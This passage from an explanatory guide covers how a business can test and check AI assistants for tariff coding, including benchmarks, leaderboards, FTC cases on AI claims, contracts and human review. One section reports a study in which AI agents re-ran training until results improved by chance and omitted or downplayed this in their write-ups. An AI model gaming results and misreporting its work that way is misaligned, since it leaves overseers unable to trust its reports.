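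All this assumes that nobody catches a wrong code before the company files it. Having staff check the codes would reduce the cost of errors for both assistants, but the checking would also cost money.

### Why published scores can't replace the trial

AI companies and research groups publish hundreds of test results. Using them to make a shortlist would save the broker a good deal of time, since a model that does badly on every public test is unlikely to be the best one for customs work.

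Benchmark scores are much less informative for comparing leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. But Hong found a 17-point gap between them on tasks from Epoch's own work, where GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in the study met the standard for employees on any task.

Epoch's study is a good model for a buyer because it began with work the organisation already did and understood. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes one researcher's earlier attempt to hand his own tasks to models, which failed every one. The evidence about particular models is weaker, because the round published in October used only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and research and graphic design are very different from work with tariff codes. The 17-point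 gap shows that two models with the same index score can differ greatly on real work, but it doesn't show which would be better at customs work.

An overall score averages over different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software engineering tests alone, Claude Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but consider it bad at software engineering. Their test has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. They chose fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, including government and real estate, so a buyer in one of those would learn little from the ranking.

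The tests also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight of them in October 2026. It verified one, found three flawed, and could not judge the other four for lack of published information.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Some of the best-known rankings are based on users' votes rather than a set of correct answers. On these preference leaderboards, a visitor types a question, sees replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The largest, Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Like the manager when she first compared her two assistants, voters judge how an answer reads and often can't check whether it is correct. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena of that name, acknowledges that some voters may not read both replies carefully.

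These sites turn votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI model a strength and assumes that

*odds that A beats B = strength of A ÷ strength of B*

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If longer answers win votes because they are long, a wordy model will receive too high a strength. Style control tries to correct for this by adding a term for the difference in presentation:

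*odds that A beats B = (strength of A ÷ strength of B) × effect of the difference in style*

Suppose system A wins 60 of 100 votes against system B, which is odds of 1.5, and A's answers are much longer. If votes across the whole site show that such a difference in length multiplies the odds by 1.3, the systems' relative strength accounts for odds of 1.5 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.15. A would be expected to win only about 54 of 100 votes if its answers were as short as B's.

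In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced a correction to the site's rankings for the length of answers and their use of headings, bold text and lists. They found that length mattered most. After the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. LMArena later extended the method to the emotional tone of answers. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

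Correcting for style can move models a long way in the rankings. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes on 116 models from Compar:IA. When an answer's lead in bold text over its rival was one standard deviation larger, its odds of winning were 11% higher, after allowing for length, vocabulary and other features. Between two equal models, this would mean winning about 53% of votes instead of 50%. But adjusting for all the features together moved 36 of the models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

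Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign that correcting the ranking made it match capability more closely. For 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Correcting for formatting gave 0.70, and correcting for everything gave 0.64. The small drop from correcting for formatting could be chance.

Good answers tend to be fuller and better organised, so style control probably removes some real quality along with the bias. Votes alone can't separate the two. That would take an experiment that changes only the presentation. Steyvers and colleagues' experiment came close to this, and extra length raised only people's confidence, so at least part of the advantage of length is probably bias.

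Bold text had a stronger effect when people voted after a single exchange (16% higher odds) than when they had continued the conversation (3%). Perhaps people pay less attention to layout once they have worked with an answer, but those who continue may also differ from those who don't. In a version of the analysis broken down by subject, the estimate for law was 44%, about twice the average. Estimates for single subjects have wide margins of error, but this result gives no reason to think that people discount bold text when they read about tariffs.

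AI companies also have some influence over the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how some privately tested models on Arena and published only selected scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions and publishes the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. Arena has since added separate rankings for building websites, searching, working with documents and completing tasks as an agent. In November 2026 it divided its agent ranking into six narrower indexes, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). A ranking for documents is more relevant to the manager than a general one, but she can't use it to check whether a tariff code is right.

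### What governments ask of public buyers

The manager works for a private company and can test as much or as little as she likes. US federal agencies have less freedom. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires them to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The tests must reflect the results the agency expects in real use. An agency without access to the system's code or data must test it another way, for example by asking it questions and observing its answers, much as the manager does. Under a companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, agencies should test the products on offer, where practicable, before they choose one.

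The *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (February 2025) tells departments to test a product fully before deployment and to keep checking it once it is live. The playbook is guidance and does not specify a number of test cases or a pass mark.

The European Union puts most of the duty to test on the seller. For high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits, Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to test against measures and thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. A public body that uses such a system has to monitor it and, in many cases, assess its effect on fundamental rights before first use. These articles do not require the buyer to run its own accuracy trial. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so a buyer should check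 which already apply.

A seller can meet a general accuracy requirement by testing the system on other people's cases. A public buyer in Europe that wants to know how well the system handles the buyer's own files would therefore have to ask for a trial in the tender, or run one voluntarily.

### Testing with 30 cases and one expert

A small importer may be able to afford a broker for one day, which might cover 30 shipments. A test that small gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If a system gets 27 right and 3 wrong, its true error rate could be from about 4% to 26%. Even if it gets all 30 right, its true error rate could be nearly 10%.

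A buyer can still use a trial of this size to reject a bad system. A system that is wrong on a third of the company's goods will almost certainly make several mistakes in 30 cases, a problem that a buyer who saw only a demonstration might miss. A small buyer can therefore treat 30 cases as a screening test, start with the goods where mistakes do little harm, and have the broker code a few more shipments each month. After half a year, the sample may be large enough to give a rough estimate of the error rate, provided the vendor hasn't changed the model.

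Thirty random cases are usually too few to choose between two decent systems. In the invented trial, only one of the two assistants succeeded on 10% of the shipments, which would be about 3 cases out of 30. Even if the same system won all 3, the result could easily be luck. It would need to win 6 and lose none before luck became an unlikely explanation.

The importer can get more out of the same day by running more shipments, perhaps 150, through both systems and giving the broker only those where the codes differ. Where the systems agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so those shipments don't show which system is more accurate. In the invented trial, the assistants gave different answers on at most 41 of the 200 shipments. At that rate, 150 shipments would give the broker about 30 to settle, and about 15 of these would favor one system or the other, instead of 3. The broker should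 still see only the invoice and description, not the systems' codes.

This method shows which system is better but not how good it is, because the broker never sees the shipments for which both systems gave the same wrong code. The importer could use a few of the 30 places for randomly chosen shipments on which the systems agreed. If the broker finds even two or three wrong codes among those, the better system may still not be good enough.

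## Checking a vendor's claims

An importer who can test only 30 shipments has to rely more on vendors' claims, and even a company that can afford a full trial uses them to decide which products to try. Suppose a vendor tells the manager that its product is "98% accurate on customs codes". She can't judge that figure until she knows what the vendor counted, even though a number looks like better evidence than a well-written answer. She should ask which task the figure covers, which data the vendor used, what to compare the result with, who measured it, and how often and how the product fails.

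### A detector sold as 98% accurate

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, filed a complaint against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the company claimed its detector was over 98% accurate on all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC alleged that Workado had no reliable evidence for this, and cited testing in which the detector was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text.

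The choice of data seems to explain most of the gap. Workado said it had used blog posts and Wikipedia entries to develop the detector, but the FTC alleges that its model was trained to classify only academic writing. Workado's customers were submitting marketing text, so they could have learned very little from even a genuine score of 98% on student essays.

| Question | Workado's detector | A product for tariff codes |
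|---|---|---|
| Which task? | Telling AI-written text from human-written text | The full code, or only the first six digits? |
| Which data? | Advertised for all types of text, but allegedly suited only to academic writing | Whose goods, and which country's tariff? |
| Compared with what? | A coin toss, which is right half the time | How many codes do the clerks get right now? |
| Measured by whom? | Independent testing produced the 53% figure | The vendor, a customer or an outside tester? |
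| How does it fail? | It can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text | Is the duty too low or too high, or does it give no code? |

The last question matters even for the 53% figure. Announcing the case, the FTC quoted its consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, who said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". That is fair if 53% was its accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text, and the announcement does describe it as the accuracy rate on general-purpose content. But the FTC's longer summary ties the figure to AI-generated text alone. In that case the detector's value also depends on how often it wrongly flagged human writers. With 100 texts of each kind, the possibilities include these:

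| AI texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy | Share of flagged texts that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2 | 75.5% | 96% |
| 53 | 20 | 66.5% | 73% |
| 53 | 53 | 50% | 50% |

An editor could use the first detector well if she knew it missed nearly half of the AI-written texts, but the third is worthless. A high overall score can be just as uninformative, because if 98 of 100 test texts came from an AI, a program that always answered "AI" would score 98%.

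The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The company may make claims about how well its AI detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance. The proposed version also required Workado to post a description of its evidence on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Buyers can ask any vendor for a similar description of its evidence.

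The order doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so Workado could keep selling a detector that is right 53% of the time if it claimed no more than that. None of the nine provisions in the proposed order provided customer refunds.

### The evidence a seller must have

Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold before making a claim about a product. US law requires a "reasonable basis" at the time of the claim, so a vendor that guesses its product is 98% accurate has broken the rule even if the guess later proves right. How much evidence is enough depends on the product and the claim, the benefit to buyers if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, how easily the seller could have tested it, and what experts in the field would consider reasonable. A vendor of customs software, for example, would have trouble arguing that testing was impractical, because it can compare its codes with confirmed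 ones. A false claim could also do harm, since a wrong code can lead to a penalty.

Vendors also need evidence when they compare their AI with people. DoNotPay advertised an AI service as a substitute for a human lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's output was as good as a lawyer's and had not hired or retained any lawyers.

The rule applies only to claims that can be true or false. Sayyed (2026) argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" are puffery, the legal term for obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. A vendor therefore takes on less legal risk by being vague. If the manager gets a salesperson to replace "expert-level" with a written figure for a named task, she can test that figure and the vendor takes on a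 duty to have evidence for it.

This protection covers businesses as well as consumers. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases since 2024 about exaggerated or invented AI capabilities ("AI washing"). Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to businesses. However, the buyers in several cases were people sold money-making schemes. DLA Piper (2025) noted that seven of the first twelve cases appeared to involve business opportunities or coaching. This makes the count weaker evidence that the FTC would step in for a large company that bought a disappointing assistant.

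Companies that supply sales material can be liable too. In May 2026 the FTC accused CMG Media Corporation of selling small businesses an AI tool called "Active Listening", which supposedly picked up conversations through people's smart devices and used them to target advertisements. According to the complaint, the tool used no voice data, and the companies were reselling email lists from data brokers at a large markup. The FTC also charged two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, with giving CMG the means to deceive its customers, including marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each. Fernandez (2026) reports in *FTC locks Cox Media Group's fake Active Listening ad product* that the orders became final in August 2026. According to PPC Land, the companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

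A reseller may be repeating a figure it has never checked, so a manager who buys through one should ask who produced the figure and get the evidence from that source.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The US government has narrowed its enforcement against AI companies but still targets false claims. In 2024 the FTC banned Rytr, which sells an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generates customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to write fake ones. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December, finding that the facts in the complaint did not show a violation, but said it would still act against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, calls this a dual approach. The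 Rytr case was about what customers might do with a product, so its reversal does not change the rule that vendors must have evidence for their claims.

Air AI is the clearest later case about capability. The company claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff and, combined with its other services, make business owners large sums of money. In August 2025, the FTC alleged that customers lost as much as $250,000 and that the company rarely gave the refunds it had promised. Air AI later accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment, but its operators could not pay, so the FTC agreed to suspend all but $50,000 of it.

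FTC cases are also rare. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) reports that scrutiny has intensified and that the FTC brought more than a dozen such cases in 2025. But DLA Piper counts Air AI as the fourth case of 2025 and the twelfth since 2024, and Active Listening as the thirteenth, which means the agency filed only one new case in about nine months. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) still put the total at thirteen in late August. The manager therefore can't infer anything from the fact that the FTC has never acted against a vendor. Competitors can also sue over false AI claims under the federal Lanham Act, and a court can stop an advertising campaign before the case ends.

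The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, treats false AI claims as fraud. Fleischaker describes actions from 2024 against investment advisers that misrepresented their AI use, and says the agency has since made such claims a priority. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's head of enforcement is also looking for companies that fail to disclose their AI use properly. None of this compensates a customer, but if a vendor is publicly traded, the manager can compare the vendor's brochure with what the vendor tells investors. The annual report may show that a product advertised as finished is still only planned.

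In July 2026 the FTC addressed a different kind of deception in its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency reasons that AI companies present their systems as giving the best answers they can, so a company may deceive users if it secretly steers answers towards another goal, such as an ideological one. Errors caused by technical limits would not break the law by themselves, although DiResta notes that a company could break it by misstating how likely those errors are. A company could protect itself by disclosing its other goals, but Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that the disclosure would have to be prominent enough to change what users expect, so fine print would not be enough.

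Sayyed supports requiring evidence for testable claims. But he thinks the proposal turns slogans into promises and assumes, without evidence, that users expect a model to have no other goals. The FTC relies partly on a figure that people accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show reliance, but not what people believe about how companies train their models. He is right, since a person can accept an answer because it reads well or because checking takes too long, without any view of the developer's aims.

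Other critics object to the government judging accuracy at all. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argue that the policy would violate free speech rights, and compare it to an agency ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer. The proposal also claims that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it, and singles out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, asks how accuracy would be measured, since "accurate" could mean faithful to the training data or faithful to reality.

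The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version, and even a final version would not be binding. It would do little for a buyer like the manager, who worries mainly about ordinary error. The part about misstating the likelihood of errors is relevant to her, but the existing rule on substantiation already covers a vendor that advertises an error rate it can't support.

### Claims based on impressions

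The National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body set up by the US advertising industry, reviews whether advertisers can support their claims. Its decisions are not legally binding. Fleischaker lists three problems that the NAD has repeatedly found in AI advertising. One is marketing features as available before the company has released them. In the other two, advertisers treat an impression as a measurement, either by showing demonstrations that imply performance the product can't consistently deliver or by basing productivity figures on how productive users felt.

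One company advertised an "AI-Powered" baby monitor that it claimed could detect crying, laughing and movement. The law firm Katten reports that in the company's own tests the monitor was about 89% accurate for laughter and 78% for crying, and that detection worked only at certain distances and with the baby in the frame. In December 2025 the National Advertising Division recommended that the advertising disclose these limits clearly. A genuine video of the monitor responding to one cry could still leave parents expecting it to respond to every cry. A buyer who is shown a recorded demonstration can ask how many attempts it took and whether anyone edited out the failures.

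The best-documented productivity case concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Excel and other office programs. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division (NAD) examined Microsoft's claim that 67% of users "say they are more productive" at 6 weeks, 70% at 10 weeks and 75% after that. Microsoft had asked 885 people who used Copilot at work how far they agreed with statements about its benefits, on a five-point scale. NAD decided that the survey showed that users felt more productive but did not support an objective claim about productivity. It considered Microsoft's claim objective, despite the word "say", because it gave precise percentages and time periods. NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis.

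Another reason the rise from 67% to 75% is weak evidence is that the three figures seem, from NAD's description, to come from different groups of users. People who found Copilot unhelpful may have stopped using it before they could join the group that had used it longest. Suppose 100 people start and 67 feel more productive. If 11 of the other 33 stop using Copilot, the share rises to 67 of 89, or 75%, without anyone changing their mind.

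Microsoft argued that people won't use Copilot, or gain from it, unless they perceive a benefit. That is fair, since an assistant that staff abandon saves no time. But people can enjoy a tool that saves them no time, and NAD thought users' answers might be biased because they knew Copilot was supposed to make them productive.

During the review, Microsoft told NAD that it had, in the ordinary course of business, permanently dropped five other claims. These included claims that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster and wrote a first draft 43% faster, and a projected return of 112% to 457% over three years. NAD did not examine the dropped claims, so the decision doesn't show whether they were true. In its closing statement, Microsoft welcomed the finding that it had "robust and objective evidence" for Copilot's functions. It disagreed with NAD's conclusions about how its claims were phrased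 and what that implied, but said it would follow the recommendations.

NAD had accepted demonstrations as support for claims that Copilot can summarise documents and draft text. That seems reasonable for claims about what a product can do, but when the manager hears "can" in a sales pitch, they should ask how often the product succeeds.

She should also look for limits that don't matter to most customers but would matter to her. Microsoft's support pages stated that Copilot could summarise documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite documents of up to 3,000 words, but the advertising did not link to those pages. NAD accepted this because Microsoft's data showed that very few users reached the limits. A law firm that works with very long contracts might reach them every day.

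The manager could check a productivity claim herself by randomly choosing which clerks get the assistant, then comparing how many correct declarations each group completes per hour. The hours have to include time spent checking and correcting the assistant's work. If a clerk used to need ten minutes per declaration and now needs six, plus four for checking, the company has saved no time, even if the work feels faster.

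### The vendors' side

Vendors can reasonably object that their products may run on a new model every few months, so a careful test can be out of date by the time they publish it. Strictly requiring fresh evidence could also favour large companies that can afford constant testing. But a vendor can still date its figure and name the version it tested, and a buyer would learn more from an old figure with those details than from a new one without them. If the newer model is better, the vendor has a good reason to run the test again.

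Benchmarks are imperfect too, as Epoch AI's review of eight of them showed. NAD prefers standard industry tests but recognises that new technologies may not have any, and it has accepted companies' own tests under certain conditions. It requires evidence that fits the claim, but the evidence need not be perfect. A vendor that tested its product on 500 electronics shipments could honestly say so, and an importer of electronics would find that useful.

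General-purpose assistants are harder to check. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that accuracy is easy to define for a system that classifies medical images against known diagnoses, but not for a language model as a whole. A language model answers almost any kind of question, and many requests have no single correct answer. The three organizations compare a language model to a search engine, which nobody would describe as 83% accurate. Sayyed makes a similar point about marriage advice and persuasive essays, but accepts that accuracy is a meaningful standard for factual questions.

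A single performance figure for a general assistant would mean very little, because it would depend on which questions the tester chose. That is a reason for vendors not to advertise one. But a company that sells the assistant for tariff codes has chosen a task with right and wrong answers, so it can report results for that task. If it has no results, it can say so and offer a trial.

Honest vendors also benefit when others have to prove their claims. If other vendors claim 98% without measuring it, a vendor that has carefully measured 91% looks worse than they do.

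### Putting the claim in the contract

Regulators usually act after customers have lost money, so the manager should protect herself before she signs. Many software contracts exclude anything a salesperson said beforehand. If the 98% figure influenced her choice, she should have it written into the contract, along with the task, the data and the way errors are counted. If the vendor refuses, she has reason to doubt the figure.

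An accuracy warranty is most valuable when it refers to the buyer's own test set. The contract might state how many wrong codes the product may give on 200 shipments drawn at random from the buyer's files. A broker both sides accept would supply the correct codes. The vendor should not see the shipments in advance, because it could adjust the product to them, and every later test needs new shipments.

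The limit on wrong codes has to allow for luck. If the vendor promises a 10% error rate and the contract allows 20 wrong codes in 200, a system with exactly that error rate would fail more than 40% of the time. A sensible vendor would refuse those terms or charge for the risk. If the contract allows 27, the same system would fail only about 4% of the time, but one with a true error rate of 15% would pass roughly one time in three. A larger test reduces both risks. The two sides can share the broker's fee.

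The warranty means little if the vendor can replace the model the next day. The manager should ask for advance notice of changes, perhaps 30 days, and for the right to repeat the test and keep the old version until the test is finished. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not control the timing of changes, and urgent security fixes can't wait a month. In those cases the contract can require notice as soon as the vendor knows of the change, followed by a new test.

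If the product fails, the buyer needs to be able to leave without a penalty, recover prepaid fees and take her company's data in a usable form. Air AI promised its customers a full refund, but the promise helped most of them very little. Paying monthly, or holding back part of the price until the product passes testing, is safer because the buyer doesn't have to get that money back.

Even good terms leave much of the risk with the buyer. If the warranty allows a 10% error rate, a system that codes 5,000 shipments a year can get 500 wrong without breaching it. If the system exceeds that rate, the contract may limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid, which could be far less than the duties and penalties. A vendor that goes bankrupt may pay nothing. The customs authority will normally hold the importer responsible for the declaration, whatever the vendor has promised. The buyer also can't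 claim for a wrong code that nobody has noticed, so someone still has to check the assistant's work after the contract is signed.

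## Deciding how much human checking a system needs

The manager now has to decide how many of the assistant's codes someone should check before the company files them. That depends on how often the system is wrong, how much an error costs and how likely a reviewer is to catch it:

*expected loss = outputs × error rate × share of errors missed × cost per missed error*

The buyer can measure the error rate in a trial before purchase and estimate the costs from duties and penalties. The share of errors that human checkers miss is harder to find out, and it is the figure that fluent answers can change.

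Suppose a system gets 5% of 1,000 codes wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. Of the 50 wrong codes, 10 get through. The company then buys a better system that gets only 2% wrong, but its explanations are so polished that reviewers catch only 40% of the errors. Of the 20 wrong codes, 12 get through. To match the old result, reviewers would have to catch half of the new system's errors.

The table adds two more invented figures, $400 for each missed error and $5 for each review.

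| | Errors caught | Errors missed | Loss from missed errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, 80% caught | 40 | 10 | $4,000 | $5,000 | $9,000 |
| Better system, 40% caught | 8 | 12 | $4,800 | $5,000 | $9,800 |
| Better system, no review | 0 | 20 | $8,000 | $0 | $8,000 |
| Better system, 80% caught | 16 | 4 | $1,600 | $5,000 | $6,600 |

With the weaker reviewing, the company pays $5,000 to catch eight errors that would have cost it $3,200, so it would do better with no review at all. But it would save even more by getting the catch rate back to 80%. For a single output, review is worth the money if

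*error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of the review*

If reviewers catch 40% of the better system's errors, each review saves 0.02 × 0.4 × $400, or $3.20, on average, which is less than the $5 it costs. If a wrong code for a chemical would cost $900, each review of a chemical saves $7.20 on average. The manager could then have reviewers check the chemicals and skip the goods for which a wrong code costs $400.

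### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

The catch rates above are invented, but experiments suggest that 40% is not unusually low. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

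In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give, at random, either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

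That figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Access to a wrong answer lowered accuracy by about 14 points, which is still a large effect. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those who worked alone (77% compared with 65%), although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

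Time pressure and motivation both affected how people responded to the chatbot's answers. In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450 people, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. It also followed slightly more of the chatbot's right answers, so its members were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

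Shaw and Nave also counted how often people rejected a wrong answer and then found the right one. This happened in 19.7% of cases across all three experiments, 37.1% with payment and feedback, and 6.2% with the time limit. A clerk with forty declarations to file before noon is probably closer to the group with the time limit.

The third experiment can't show whether the payment or the feedback mattered more. But in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback improved people's judgment without payment for right answers. The manager can give reviewers feedback by having the broker tell them which errors they missed.

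Shaw and Nave think people surrender partly because the chatbot's answers are fluent and confident, but they did not vary the style of those answers. They also counted every accepted wrong answer as surrender, although some people may have thought carefully and been persuaded. Better evidence comes from experiments by Park and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues, in which a confident tone or an added explanation made people less likely to question an answer. Fluency seems to lower scrutiny, but neither experiment shows that fluency alone could cut a catch rate from 80% to 40%.

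A reviewer who is unsure of a code should send it to the broker. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are less willing to admit they don't know when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. The manager could add "not sure" to the standard answers on the review form and avoid treating referrals as a sign of poor work.

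### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers may also get worse at finding errors if they no longer do the work themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items on their own.

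The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by an average of 21 points. But their accuracy on new items, right after the help ended, was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline came from fake items, while people recognised real news about as well as before.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* presents this decline as people getting worse at detecting misinformation on their own, but the study's other measurement makes that less certain. At the start of the last session, before anyone had used the chatbot that day, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. A lasting loss of skill should have shown up there too. People may have been tired by the end of a session, or still in the habit of relying on the chatbot. The study also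 had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so some of the decline may have come from boredom with the study.

Shaw and Nave cite an observational study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) as a sign that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI can become worse at diagnosis without it.

Reviewers may not notice such a decline. According to MIT News, roughly a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes, even as performance fell. The manager could have each reviewer code ten shipments a month without the assistant and compare the results with the broker's codes. This would keep reviewers in practice, and if their scores fell, she would know that they may also be missing more of the assistant's errors.

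### What Deloitte's review missed

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The errors in the report Deloitte delivered the following July included references to academic works that do not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

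In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said its team had used ChatGPT and an in-house AI tool to complete and format citations and to shorten the summary of a court case, which must have looked like clerical work. The firm had trained the team to check AI output against the source materials. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output, and "while this review corrected some errors, not all were identified".

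In October, Deloitte's chief executive gave a somewhat different account, apologising to the department and accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It is therefore unclear whether the reviewers checked the references and missed the errors or hardly checked them.

SightsIn Plus' *Deloitte to refund Australian government over AI errors* identifies the outside reader who found the errors as Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney. A journalist sent a list of errors to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report. The department has since released the list, which shows how plausible the references looked. Two were to books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a real scholar who had written a different book on the rule of law. She confirmed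 that neither existed. Another gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. The report cited it to support a point about software design, but the article was about conditions on welfare payments.

Anyone without legal training could have discovered in a few minutes that the books did not exist. But a reviewer would have had to look up every reference, including the many that seemed normal. The Carney reference was harder to check, because someone had to open the article and understand its argument.

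The department had agreed to the use of AI for analysing computer code, but Deloitte had not told it about the citations. The department asked for the final instalment of A$97,587 back, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. By December, the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). A supplier that uses AI should therefore count both any refund and lost business in the cost of a missed error.

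### When a system reports on its own work

After an AI agent finishes a task, a busy supervisor may read only the agent's report on its work, which can be misleading. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

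Both agents made their work look more successful than it was in their write-ups. When they struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned these repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both agents described the new methods in detail, although the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

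Owen and Bye point out that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A supervisor could have checked every sentence and still been misled by what the write-ups left out. The researchers had to check each result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of delegating the work.

This was a single, very difficult research task, so it doesn't show how often agents mislead people about routine work. Still, if an assistant reports that it has verified 200 codes against the tariff, the manager should ask for a log of what it looked up and how many attempts it made, and have someone repeat a few of the checks.

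### Five ways to check

The table compares five methods for 1,000 codes from the better system, of which 20 are wrong. It assumes that ordinary reviewers catch 40% of errors, the broker charges $40 per code and catches every error, and a clerk who codes a shipment from scratch costs $10 and gets 15% wrong.

| Method | Errors it should find | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers check every code | 8 | $5,000 |
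| The broker audits 100 codes at random | 2 | $4,000 |
| The manager plants 50 known errors among the codes for review | None directly, but it measures the catch rate | $250, plus preparation |
| A clerk codes every shipment without seeing the assistant's answer, and the broker settles differences | At least 17 | About $16,600 |
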